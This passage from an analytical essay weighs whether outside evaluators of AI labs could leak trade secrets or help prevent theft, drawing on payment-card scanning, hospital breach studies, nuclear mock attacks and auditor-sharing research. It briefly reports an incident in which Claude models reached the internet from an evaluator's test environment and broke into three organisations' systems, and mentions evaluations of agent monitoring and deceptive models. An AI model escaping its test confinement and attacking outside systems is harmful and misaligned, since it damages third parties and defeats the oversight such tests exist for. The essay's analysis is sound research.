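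The whole-lab proposal would let inspectors see all these messages, which OpenAI does not show even to assessors it chose itself. AI Frontiers may be right that companies could easily arrange this access, but this first round of agreements makes it very doubtful that they would allow it.

### Could secrets leak through the evaluators?

None of these accounts describes a secret reaching a rival through an evaluator, and the evaluators take precautions against leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and limits who knows what. Its staff sign in to most services from preapproved devices, and it says researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to study. An outside auditor examined these defences for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, but a Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls at one point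 in time and does not test how well they work over the following months. Apollo Research also tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical.

Attackers have targeted METR twice. In March 2026, they stole an API key, a code that lets a program query AI models, and used it for three weeks. They consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) investigated both incidents with its security consultants and believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

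The stolen key worked only for public models, so the thieves got only what a customer could buy. A key to an unreleased model would have been worth much more to a competitor. Companies can reduce the risk of such a theft by making evaluators work on company devices, as OpenAI did in the summer.

A leak could also happen legally, through a takeover. thezvi cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If an AI company bought an evaluation firm that had worked inside its competitors, it would gain employees who remembered what they saw there. Confidentiality agreements would still bind those employees, but the competitors would have to trust the buyer to respect the agreements.

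The absence of a reported leak says little about how likely one is. Suppose that every embedded arrangement has the same independent chance e of leaking a secret to a rival. The chance that n arrangements all stay free of leaks is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

At least five arrangements have given outsiders inside access: the Redwood scientist's research at Anthropic, the two tests of agent monitoring, the Hugging Face investigation and METR's current work at Anthropic. If e, the chance that an arrangement leads to a leak, were 0.45, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the five did. Five arrangements without a leak would therefore rule out only values of e above about 0.45 at the 95% confidence level.

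If inspections remove a quarter of the background leakage, the break-even value of e is 0.14 for a secret with a background risk of 40% and 0.013 for one with a risk of 5%. It would take 20 clean arrangements to show that e is below the first value and about 230 to show that it is below the second. These counts are optimistic because the break-even values apply to a full year of inspections, while the two tests of agent monitoring lasted three weeks each and involved three people in total.

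The calculation also depends on somebody noticing a leak and reporting it, which is unlikely. Google was slow to find even Ding's uploads, and an evaluator who describes a training method to a friend at another company leaves no such trace. There is no public count of incidents, and both sides have a reason to keep a leak quiet, since the company would look careless and the evaluator could lose access to every other company.

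Evaluators like METR also have unusually strong reasons to be careful, because their work depends on companies letting them in and one proven leak could end it. A low rate of leaks through them would therefore be encouraging evidence about neutral inspectors, but almost no evidence about inspectors from a rival government, which would reward them for passing on what they learned.

### Why the visits do not show whether inspections prevent theft

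The protective effect is even harder to estimate from these cases, because the visits were not meant to test defences against theft. The evaluators looked for models that deceive their developers and for gaps in the systems that monitor AI agents. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses at OpenAI. The company says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but the two evaluators have not verified this. Better monitoring might stop an AI agent from sending code to an outsider, but it would not have caught a human thief such as Ding.

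Outsiders assigned to look for security flaws can find ones that a developer has missed. In July 2025, a US government team at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two such flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have used the flaws against the product's users, so finding them protected customers more than it protected OpenAI's secrets.

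Outside evaluations can themselves cause security problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet while working in or with an outside evaluator's test environment and then broke into the systems of three organisations. The incidents harmed those organisations and are not evidence that Anthropic lost any secrets, but they show that a company that brings in an evaluator also relies on the evaluator's systems.

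To measure fairly directly how well inspections protect a company's technology, an embedded evaluator could try to smuggle out harmless documents, as an inspector might have done at Google, and try again after the company had made its fixes.

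## Whether security audits reduce breaches in other industries

The evaluators inside AI companies were mostly looking for dangerous behaviour in models, so we can learn little about theft from their visits. In other industries, checks on defences against theft are routine. American hospitals, defence contractors and shops that accept payment cards must all meet security standards, and someone checks whether they do, though not always thoroughly.

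The best way to find out whether security audits work would be to assign them to companies at random and count later thefts. The available research uses weaker designs. One team tested the auditors, others compared breaches across hospitals, and RAND compared the security rules of several industries.

### A web shop with 35 planted flaws

Visa, Mastercard and the other big card brands require every business that handles card data to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. Most online shops show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and passing a remote scan. A vendor's software probes the website over the internet, and the vendor issues a certificate if the site passes. To test these vendors, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a web shop with 35 known flaws and ordered scans of it as ordinary customers (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020).

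A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of the flaws. The other six concerned data storage, such as keeping full card numbers unencrypted, which nobody can see from outside. The rules required the shop to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before it got a certificate. Rahaman and colleagues tried six scanning services. After each scan, they fixed only what the vendor required and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

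| Scanner | Officially approved | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six vendors certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. One vendor used another's technology (Scanners 1 and 4), so a customer could pay six times as much for the same result.

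None of the scanners detected that the shop sent login details without encryption, or that an attacker could send commands to the database through the login form. But vendors also passed flaws that they had found, which better scanning software would not have prevented. All six vendors found that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but four of them certified the shop anyway.

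Rahaman and colleagues suggest that vendors may be lenient because a strict vendor could lose customers who are tired of failing. An AI company's auditor would have the same incentive if the company could choose and pay the auditor. The council that runs the card standard tries to counter this by testing vendors on its own flawed websites, which it keeps changing so that vendors cannot learn the answers. It also warns or removes vendors after complaints. Whoever accredits auditors for AI companies could run similar tests with a mock data centre.

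This was a small test, with six vendors and one website, and it did not cover on-site audits. An on-site auditor can examine database settings and interview employees, and might have found much more. But generally only merchants with over a million card transactions a year need an on-site audit. For the rest, the standard depends largely on whether they answer a questionnaire honestly. The longest version has 340 questions, and a scanner can check the answers to only 31.

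Rahaman and colleagues then wrote a less intrusive scanner and ran it on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. Of these sites, 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification, and 43% had two or more. Much of this was due to one flaw: 760 sites loaded external scripts without checking them for tampering. Other flaws were rarer; for example, 59 sites had a database open to the internet.

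The researchers assumed that these shops had passed their scans, because banks require it, but did not confirm this. They also had no comparable group of shops without certificates, so the 86% shows that certification leaves many flaws in place but not whether it reduces them. In the best-known failure, the retailer Target lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013 although it was officially compliant. This doesn't show that the standard fails to reduce thefts either, because nobody knows how many similar ones it prevented.

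### Why hospitals with more security tools had more breaches

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison, because US law requires them to disclose breaches of patient data and detailed records exist of the security tools they own. But a well-run hospital may buy more tools, comply with more rules and also have fewer breaches for unrelated reasons, such as careful staff. This would make security spending look more effective than it is. A hospital with good monitoring also notices more of its breaches, which would make the spending look useless or even harmful.

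Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, dealt with part of this problem by looking at timing. They separated investments that hospitals made before a breach from those made in response to one. The data covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* They used a Cox proportional hazard model, whose general form is

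h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which hospitals that have not yet had a breach suffer one at time t, h₀(t) is the rate for a baseline hospital, and the x's are characteristics such as the type of investment. A negative β means a lower rate of breaches.

Organizations that invested in security early had lower breach rates than those that invested after a breach. Later breaches cannot have prompted the early investments, but good management could still contribute to the difference, because careful managers may both invest early and avoid breaches in other ways.

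Kwon and Johnson also found that hospitals benefited more from early security investment when they made it voluntarily than when outside pressure forced them to. If AI companies behave similarly, one that buys a monitoring system to satisfy an auditor may get less out of it than one that wanted the system anyway. Required security could still be better than none.

Kwon and Johnson's earlier paper, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), examined compliance itself in 243 hospitals, using equations in which compliance and breaches could affect each other. Compliance had no effect on security in hospitals with mature security operations. It did improve protection among the worst hospitals, according to Kroll (2014), the security firm whose survey data the study used. The study measured compliance by hospitals' own assessments, not by auditors'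 findings.

That pattern makes sense if a standard mainly sets a minimum. A hospital below the minimum has to improve, while one already above it only has to produce the paperwork. Since many AI developers may already meet RAND's two lowest security levels, an audit against a basic standard might change little at the leading companies but more at a new or careless one.

The largest of these studies produced a stranger result. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 breaches. They measured investment by counting how many of a list of security tools each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. They expected hospitals with more tools to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite. Their estimates for all hospitals together can be written as

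log odds of a breach = a + 0.34 × tools + (b + 0.02 × tools) × years since 2005

The terms a and b are the starting level and yearly trend that do not depend on the number of tools. In 2005, each extra tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach, since e^0.34 is about 1.4. The further increase of 0.02 per year was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Hospitals with more security tools may have had more recorded breaches because they detected more of them or held more data worth stealing. The counting method could also have contributed. When a chain of hospitals suffered a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in the chain as breached, because most of them shared an index of patients. Hospitals in large chains therefore had more chances to be counted, and if they also owned more tools, tools and recorded breaches would rise together. For 2005 to 2010,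 this method gave 515 breached hospitals, while Kwon and Johnson had counted 234 from the same sources.

Angst and colleagues explain the result differently. They think some hospitals adopt security "substantively", building it into daily work, while others adopt it only "symbolically", to look respectable. They couldn't observe this directly, so they used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. The link between security tools and breaches grew stronger each year in the symbolic group, while in the substantive group it started stronger but did not change significantly.

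It is sensible for audits to check whether a company really uses its security tools, but this study is weak evidence for doing so. The model formed the two groups from the breach records themselves, so it is not surprising that one group had a worse record. More tools also did not go with fewer breaches in the substantive group. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that by 2013 an extra tool went with about 70% higher odds of a breach in the substantive group and about 40% higher odds in the symbolic group.

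Outside health care, *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 US-listed firms for eight years, similarly found that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless awareness of security also improves.

These studies measure tools, spending or compliance, not audits. The closest evidence about inspection is a 2006 study by Levin, cited by Angst and colleagues, which found that hospitals facing active inspections and enforcement were more likely to adopt quality-management programmes in earnest. Those programmes were not about security, but the finding suggests that inspectors can sometimes get organisations to follow through on their commitments.

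### When defence contractors assessed themselves

Defence contractors are a better match for AI companies than hospitals, because foreign states want the contractors' secrets. The US Department of Defense requires contractors to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and at first let them confirm their own compliance. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, describes what auditors found when they examined a sample of contractors in 2019. Some lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), failed to manage known software flaws properly or protected the sensitive information poorly. The department now requires many contractors to undergo an independent assessment before they can win certain contracts.

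Similarly, the health department at first relied mostly on health-care organisations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

Both cases are good evidence that companies overstate their own security, whether from dishonesty or because they misunderstand the rules, but weaker evidence that audits improve it. To show improvement, someone would have to audit the same contractors again, find fewer gaps, and show that thieves also took less. Mitch and colleagues give no such figures. An AI company's published security policy therefore deserves some scepticism until an outsider has compared it with the company's systems, but how much safer the company will be afterwards is unknown.

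### Auditors who lacked staff or power

Mitch and colleagues compared security rules in several American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They concluded that an effective system needs four elements: clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and an institution with enough authority, staff and expertise. Where any of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

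Health privacy regulators have had too few investigators. The number fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, dropping to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The rules cover more than a million organisations, or roughly 17,000 per investigator when there were 60. Inspectors of frontier AI companies would have only a handful to visit, so the number of inspectors should matter less than whether they understand the technology.

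A shortage of staff can also lead people to bypass the process. The programme that approves cloud services for US government use could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used unapproved services rather than wait. AI companies release new models and reorganise their computing systems quickly, so they would be similarly tempted if every change required an auditor's approval.

The electricity industry's standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them, until Congress gave the industry's reliability body the power to impose penalties in 2005. The government had not revised its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered it irrelevant. An auditor could have checked every item in that guidance without learning whether a plant could withstand a modern attack.

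Even regulators with strong powers seldom punish companies. They usually give a company a plan and a deadline for closing its security gaps, and reserve penalties for serious or repeated failures. This approach may well protect secrets better than fines would, because employees who expect help are more likely to tell the auditor about a problem. But it works only if the regulator checks that the gaps have been closed. In the payment-card test, vendors saw the open database but did not insist on a fix, so finding it did not improve security.

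Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little public data on companies' actual security to tell which of the systems they compared protects best. Their four elements are better at explaining why companies follow rules than why thieves fail. Their report also draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, but relatively few of them worked at AI companies at the time.

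### Mock attacks instead of paperwork

American nuclear power plants undergo a different kind of inspection, which tests whether their defences work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years. A team with simulated weapons and explosives tries to get past the guards and reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. The exercise shows whether the guards respond in time when an alarm goes off, whereas a conventional audit might confirm only that the plant has enough trained guards and working alarms.

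Thieves often combine small weaknesses that look harmless separately. An auditor might accept a slow response to alarms and, elsewhere in the report, a door that takes two minutes to force. A mock intruder will discover that the two together let someone into the plant before anyone responds.

The computer-security version is a penetration test, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission. Mitch and colleagues sketch three regulatory systems for AI developers, the strictest of which includes audits, in-person inspections and penetration tests by government specialists. They also suggest that the government could offer these penetration tests to AI companies without new regulation.

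The company could stage a mock theft of model weights without exposing any real ones, by putting a worthless file of the same size on the same kind of server and asking the testers to get it out. This would test whether anyone notices several terabytes leaving the network. It would also require much less access than an inspection of code and internal messages, although testers who broke in might come across real secrets.

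A successful mock attack proves that there is a way in, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that there is none, since the testers may have lacked time or skill. Mock attacks also follow rules to protect people, which a real attacker would ignore. Because nuclear guards carry real weapons, they have to be told that an exercise is under way, so they may be more alert than usual. Testers at an AI company could send staff a fake email but could not blackmail an engineer or threaten her family.

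A determined state is especially hard for a penetration test to imitate. RAND's highest level of attacker has a thousand specialists working for several years, while a test might involve a few people for a few weeks. A company that stops the testers has learned something useful about its defenses against criminals, but not much about whether it could stop an intelligence agency.

### Which thieves an ordinary audit would stop

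The payment-card test can give a rough idea of how much an audit's value depends on the attacker. Suppose a company has all 29 flaws that the scanners could have found, and an attacker has the same chance of exploiting each one within a year, independently of the others. The shop still had 7 flaws when it passed the best scanner's audit and 25 when it passed the worst's. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting in through at least one flaw.

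| Chance of exploiting each flaw | No flaws fixed | After the best scanner | After the worst scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 7% | 22% |
| 10% | 95% | 52% | 93% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The best scanner removes about 73% of the risk from the weakest attacker, 45% from the middle one and less than 1% from the strongest. The fixes help far less against a skilled attacker, who needs only one of the remaining flaws. These percentages are illustrative, because a real company would not have so many flaws at once and some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. They also overstate the protection against a state, which can try routes that no website scanner examines, such as bribing an employee or compromising a supplier.

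Security audits can also miss insiders such as Linwei Ding, who can copy files without exploiting any flaw in a website. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI companies more access to government programmes for vetting staff. Vetting might reveal an employee's hidden debts or foreign ties, which an audit of servers would not, but it could easily miss someone who decides to steal only after a rival offers him a job.

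Like model weights, card numbers and patient records are files on servers, so the results from shops and hospitals apply better to weights than to algorithmic insights. But a thief who wants weights is probably more capable than one who wants card numbers.

A remote scan may be justified even if it prevents very few thefts, because its chance of leaking a training method is close to zero. The auditor sees only what any visitor from the internet could see, plus whatever can be learned from the results. An on-site audit might prevent more thefts, but the auditor would learn how the company protects its secrets and might see some of them. Before accepting that risk, a company should want better evidence of protection than a certificate.

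AI companies also lack a common standard for such a certificate. According to Mitch and colleagues, the security frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published refer to a mix of standards, including general information security standards and RAND's levels for protecting weights. An auditor could truthfully report that two companies had each met their chosen standard even if one could stop a foreign intelligence service and the other only amateurs.

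## Leaks between rivals that share an auditor

A listed American company must hire an outside accounting firm to certify its accounts. A few very large firms audit most big companies, so competitors often share an auditor. These auditors check accounts, not defences against theft, but they see much that a competitor would like to know. They talk to senior executives, review board minutes and assess how the company intends to use its assets (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2014, *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions*). Their professional code forbids them to disclose confidential information about a client without its consent.

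Public records identify the auditors of thousands of companies over several decades, so auditing offers more data than any other kind of inspection on whether inspectors carry secrets between rivals.

The data show which auditor a company chose and what the company did afterwards, but not what the auditor told it. A company that avoids its competitor's auditor is afraid of a leak, but there may never have been one. If two clients of the same auditor start to operate in similar ways, the auditor may have given both the same general advice, for example on how to keep costs down. This is allowed, because the profession does not treat general expertise gained at a client as confidential. A secret has leaked only if the auditor passes on something specific that the other client was trying to hide. In the break-even formula, e is the chance of such a leak, and it is the hardest of the three to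 observe.

### How rivals avoid each other's auditors

In 1989 Ernst & Whinney, Coca-Cola's auditor since 1924, merged with Arthur Young, PepsiCo's auditor since 1965. The new firm, Ernst & Young, gave up PepsiCo, reportedly because Coca-Cola asked it to. Sarich and Brown's company history *Ernst & Young* (2018) adds a commercial reason, which is that Coca-Cola paid $14 million a year for its audit and PepsiCo $8.8 million. PepsiCo moved to KPMG. In 1997 Ernst & Young and KPMG planned to merge, which would have given Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the same auditor again. The plan collapsed a few months later, partly because of regulators, but analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1998) also blamed clients' worries about sharing an auditor with a direct competitor.

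None of these accounts mentions an actual leak. To find out whether such fears are common, the accounting researcher Aobdia studied the big audit mergers of 1989 and 1998 in his doctoral dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, and published the results in 2015. A merger changes the auditor's size and expertise for all its clients, but only some of them end up sharing it with a rival. Aobdia found that those clients left more often than the rest, probably because of the rival. The reluctance to share an auditor was stronger in concentrated industries that competitors could easily move into, and among the more secretive manufacturers.

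Some clients may have left for other reasons, such as not wanting to appear to collude. Aobdia therefore also studied events that changed how much a leak would harm a company. One was a large cut in import tariffs, which exposes an industry to more competition. Another was a 1994 Texas court decision that weakened noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. Once employees can take secrets to rivals, a company gains less by not sharing an auditor with them.

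Zhao (2021), in *The Impact of Trade Secrets Law on Auditor Sharing Among Peer Companies*, studied the opposite change, the adoption of the inevitable disclosure doctrine by some state courts. The doctrine lets a company stop a former employee from taking a similar job elsewhere, so rivals have to rely more on other ways of learning that company's secrets. California rejects the doctrine, so xAI could not use it against OpenAI. Zhao used 226,600 observations of pairs of companies in the same industry, from 2000 to 2017. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) reports on Young Hoon Kim's research into competitors with the same investors. These investors lose less if one of their companies learns from another.

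| Event | Effect on the cost of a leak | What happened to auditor sharing among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Large tariff cuts, 1989–2005 | Higher, because competition increases | Fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 19% (Aobdia) |
| Texas weakens noncompete agreements, 1994 | Lower, because staff can carry secrets anyway | Rose by about 1 point, against an average of 22% (Aobdia) |
| State courts adopt the inevitable disclosure doctrine | Higher, because staff carry fewer secrets | No change on average, but companies with trade secrets shared less (Zhao) |
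| BlackRock buys Barclays Global Investors, 2009 | Lower, because more rivals have a common owner | Newly connected companies became 7.9% more likely to share (George Mason University) |

All four results fit the idea that companies fear leaks through auditors, although the last has another possible explanation. Kim argues that common owners encourage auditor sharing because it can improve audits.

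The results on Texas and on the disclosure doctrine also fit the break-even model, in which an inspector who leaks secrets does the most harm where few secrets leak in other ways. Companies seem to consider this when they choose auditors. By the same reasoning, the AI companies based in California, where a court is less likely to stop an engineer from joining a competitor, have somewhat less to lose from sharing an evaluator than they would in a state that restricts such moves. This applies to what engineers can remember, but much less to model weights.

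But the effects are small. If companies chose at random among five auditors of equal size, 20% of pairs would share one, and in Aobdia's samples about 19% to 22% did. Companies that fear leaks must therefore also have strong reasons to hire the same firm as their rivals. When an auditor wins an industry leader as a client, other companies tend to hire it too, according to the University of Michigan's *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* (2016).

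Companies also seem to worry more about sharing an audit partner, the senior accountant in charge of an audit, than about sharing an audit firm. Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2021), in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that competitors were less likely to share a partner when they thought a leak would be costly, but that this worry did not stop them from using the same local office. In Zhao's study, companies with trade secrets did avoid the office that audited a rival, so the two studies disagree on whether the worry extends to offices. But if companies mainly fear one person knowing both sides' secrets, an audit firm can address much of their concern by assigning separate teams.

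Whether separate teams actually prevent leaks is another matter, because colleagues in the same office talk to each other.

### What happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed

When Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find a new auditor. Because the clients had not chosen to leave, researchers can use the collapse to test whether sharing an auditor affects what companies do.

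Aobdia first predicted decisions such as how much each company would invest from its ordinary characteristics. He took the part that these did not explain and calculated how far apart two companies were. He then compared this distance in 2001, before the collapse, with the distance in 2003. In simplified form, the test is

extra divergence = (D₂₀₀₃ − D₂₀₀₁ for pairs that shared an Andersen office) − (D₂₀₀₃ − D₂₀₀₁ for other pairs)

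where D is the distance between two companies' unexplained decisions. For the main test, he assumed that two Andersen clients had shared an office if their headquarters were in the same metropolitan area, and records of the actual offices gave similar results. Each company appears in many pairs, which can make chance patterns look significant. He therefore reran the analysis 1,000 times with the auditor links assigned to random pairs, to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large.

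Before Andersen collapsed, clients of the same auditor were more similar in their investment, research and development, advertising and overhead costs than companies with different auditors. After the collapse, the companies that had shared Andersen became less similar. The dissertation also found some evidence that these effects were stronger among clients of the same auditor's office.

Two companies' reported figures can also look alike because their shared auditor applies the same accounting habits to both. Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe (2011) found that two clients of the same large auditor reported more uniform earnings, even when this made the reports less faithful to what was happening in each business. Such habits could explain part of the similarity that Aobdia measured, without any information passing between the companies. But he found no major difference, after Andersen collapsed,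 between pairs of its clients that moved to the same new auditor and pairs that moved to different ones. If accounting habits explained all of the similarity, the pairs that still shared an auditor should have stayed more alike. Aobdia's explanation is that the collapse scattered Andersen's staff and broke the personal contacts through which information had travelled.

The collapse also left some pairs of companies that had previously had different auditors with the same local audit office. In *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026) studied whether these pairs then made more use of each other's inventions, by counting how often one company's patents cited the other's. Their data cover 162,483 pairs of companies from 2000 to 2018.

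Companies that used the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs did. When both companies did a lot of research, the difference was 8.6%. The pairs that Andersen's collapse had brought together cited each other 6.0% more often than before, but only after the new auditors had had time to get to know their clients. Sharing an audit firm without sharing an office made much less difference.

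Tian and colleagues say their evidence does not imply that auditors passed on confidential technical information. Patents are public, and the effect was stronger for inventions that other companies could readily use. They think auditors helped clients recognise which published inventions were worth building on. This is reasonable, but patent citations would be unlikely to reveal a leak, since a company that used a rival's secret method would have no reason to cite it.

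This kind of help may be harmless in accounting but dangerous in AI, where what an accountant might treat as general expertise could be a company's secret. Researchers publish far more ideas for improving models than any company can test at scale, and a company that has tested some of them knows which ones work. An evaluator who told a competitor "that published method is worth trying" would reveal no code or documents, but could save the competitor months of failed experiments.

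### Hiring the auditor a competitor has just dismissed

A company that wants to learn from a rival could hire the rival's former auditor. Kleppe (2025), in *Do companies realize operational benefits from engaging a competitor's former auditor?*, found that companies' operating performance improved significantly after they hired an auditor that a competitor had recently dismissed. The gains came from higher margins rather than higher revenue, as one would expect if the auditor had seen how the competitor kept its costs low.

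The improvement could have less suspicious explanations. A company in trouble may replace its auditor and cut costs at about the same time, and a company that has had a bad year will often do better the next year whoever audits it. Kleppe reports that the improvement varied in predictable ways with the characteristics of the auditors and competitors involved, which makes pure coincidence less likely.

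Kleppe's conclusion has become more cautious over time. *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance* (Kleppe, 2020) concluded that companies' worries about sharing an auditor rested on "real information spillover costs". The 2025 article says only that auditors "may be sharing useful information". Kleppe's August 2020 working paper also found that the switching companies paid their new auditor significantly more than usual, apparently not for better audits. They may have been paying for the auditor's knowledge, much of which could have been legitimate industry expertise.

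The proposed bar on evaluators working at two AI companies at once would not prevent such a switch, since the assignments would not overlap. The auditor in Kleppe's study also had less reason to be discreet because it no longer had a client relationship to protect. A waiting period between assignments would help protect insights that lose their value within weeks or months, but not those that stay valuable for years.

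### Cheaper takeovers

The strongest evidence that auditors disclose particular secrets comes from takeovers. A company considering a bid wants to know how well the target is really doing and the lowest price its managers would accept. If the two companies have the same auditor, the auditor may know much of this.

Dhaliwal and colleagues studied acquisitions of listed American companies from 1985 to 2010. Among deals in which both sides used one of the largest audit firms, about 26% involved a shared auditor, close to the 25% that four firms of equal size would produce by chance. But companies were more likely to receive a bid from a client of their own auditor. The premium that buyers paid over a target's market value averaged 45.8%. It was about 4.2 percentage points lower with a shared auditor, which saved the buyer about $36 million on an average deal of $1.24 billion.

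Investors' reactions also support this. When the companies announced a deal, the target's shares returned 1.8% less if the two shared an auditor, and the buyer's returned 0.7% more. If the auditor had only helped two suitable companies find each other, both companies' shareholders should have benefited.

The effect on premiums and on the target's returns nearly doubled when the two companies used the same office of the audit firm. Conversations between colleagues would explain this better than common accounting habits, which should extend across the whole firm. The effect remained after Dhaliwal and colleagues controlled for the distance between the companies and for any directors or financial advisers they shared. It was concentrated among small targets. The researchers had expected this because the managers of a large target are more likely to get prominent positions at the buyer, which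 gives the auditor a reason to keep them happy.

Dhaliwal and colleagues consider the results consistent with a breach of confidentiality, but not a widespread one, since the effect came mainly from deals in which the same office audited both companies. Clients may sometimes have known that the auditor was putting them in touch, and a target's auditors may have been more forthcoming with colleagues during the buyer's legitimate checks. Cai and others found that shared auditors were associated with higher returns for buyers but found no significant effect on premiums or on the target's returns, so the loss to targets is less certain than the gain to buyers. Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest that Cai's team may have reached different results because it had stricter data requirements.

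Stricter rules seem to have helped. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the requirements for auditors' independence in 2002, and the effect was weaker afterwards, although it persisted among companies that used the same audit office.

Even this study does not give a value for e. An average saving of $36 million could mean that every buyer learned a little and saved that amount, or that one in five learned something important and saved $180 million while the rest learned nothing. In the second case, a target would have a one-in-five chance of a serious leak.

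Documented leaks are rare. A client, Consolidata, sued the audit firm now called Grant Thornton over the disclosure of confidential information and won. Aobdia had trouble finding public examples since then. He adds that the case gave auditors a strong incentive to hide any leak, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that leaks are rare.

In another case, Grant Thornton questioned whether one client would ever receive the money a customer owed it, because the customer was also a client and the auditors knew it could not pay. They had to either use what they knew about one client in auditing the other or approve accounts they had reason to doubt. An evaluator would face a similar choice after discovering a dangerous flaw at one AI company and then seeing a competitor about to release a model with the same flaw.

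### Why rivals share auditors anyway

Auditors do a better job when they know an industry, and they learn it by working for several companies in it. Kang and colleagues found that when companies were not worried about leaks, sharing an audit partner could mean lower fees and fewer accounting errors. *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices* reports better audits where partners in the same office have more opportunity to share industry knowledge. The same conversations seem to make takeovers cheaper, so an audit firm that stopped them entirely would probably lose some audit quality as well.

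Clients can also gain from information that reaches them through the auditor. *Common Auditors in the Supply Chain and Supplier's Performance* finds that suppliers that share an auditor with their customers earn higher profits and distort demand less as orders pass along the supply chain. A supplier and its customer both benefit from a good demand forecast, but competitors seldom share such an interest.

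Apollo Research's argument for letting evaluators work at several AI companies also applies to inspections of defences against theft. An inspector who had seen a forgotten server at one company could look for the same mistake at others. The companies would lose little if this knowledge spread, because they do not compete on server settings. They compete on training methods, but an evaluator can get better at testing models without comparing those methods.

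Exclusive inspectors would also cost more. Aobdia found some evidence that auditors charge clients extra when the clients are worried about leaks.

### Why AI evaluators are a harder case

Financial auditors learn mostly what a company spends on research. They may know that a project cost $200 million without understanding how the product works, and Tian and colleagues mention this lack of technical expertise as one reason to doubt that auditors could spread innovations. AI evaluators have to understand the technology to do their job, and some could rebuild a training method from memory. An evaluator could therefore reveal much more in a careless conversation than a financial auditor could.

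A leak from an AI inspection could also do far more damage than one from an accounting firm. Most of what an accounting firm sees loses its value once the company publishes its results or completes the deal, but a training method may remain useful for years. In East Germany's espionage, a few items brought most of the benefit. If AI leaks are similarly uneven, averages like those in the auditor studies would be a poor guide to the risk, because they could look reassuring for years before one leak did more harm than all the earlier ones together.

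There are also very few evaluators. PepsiCo could leave Ernst & Young for another large firm, but METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that objected would find few other organisations with similar skills. Leaks are also hard to measure because there are so few developers. Five AI companies form only ten pairs, whereas Tian and colleagues detected a difference of 6.6% using more than 160,000 pairs.

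Evaluators may later work for a competitor of the company they inspected. Accounting offers only a partial model for handling this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts companies from hiring senior finance staff directly from their current auditor, and a study that Geiger sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission found signs of manipulated earnings at companies that had done so. The rule is meant to keep auditors from going easy on a future employer, but it does not stop them from taking a client's secrets to a competitor. An AI company might want a contract that prevents this by restricting where evaluators can work next, but California's courts may not enforce it, and good researchers may refuse to give up their best job prospects.

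Finally, large audit firms have a lot to lose. In Zhao's study, pairs of companies with trade secrets generally became less willing to share an audit office after a court adopted the disclosure doctrine, but pairs that used the largest firms became more willing. Zhao attributes this to the firms' valuable reputations and their ability to pay damages. Ernst & Young paid the US government $400 million in 1992 to settle claims over its audits of failed savings banks. The claims concerned bad audits rather than leaks, but the settlement shows how much a client or a government can recover from such a firm. A nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff could not pay even a small fraction of what a frontier training method is worth. Insurance could cover part of the gap, but to set a price, an insurer would need some idea of how likely a leak is.

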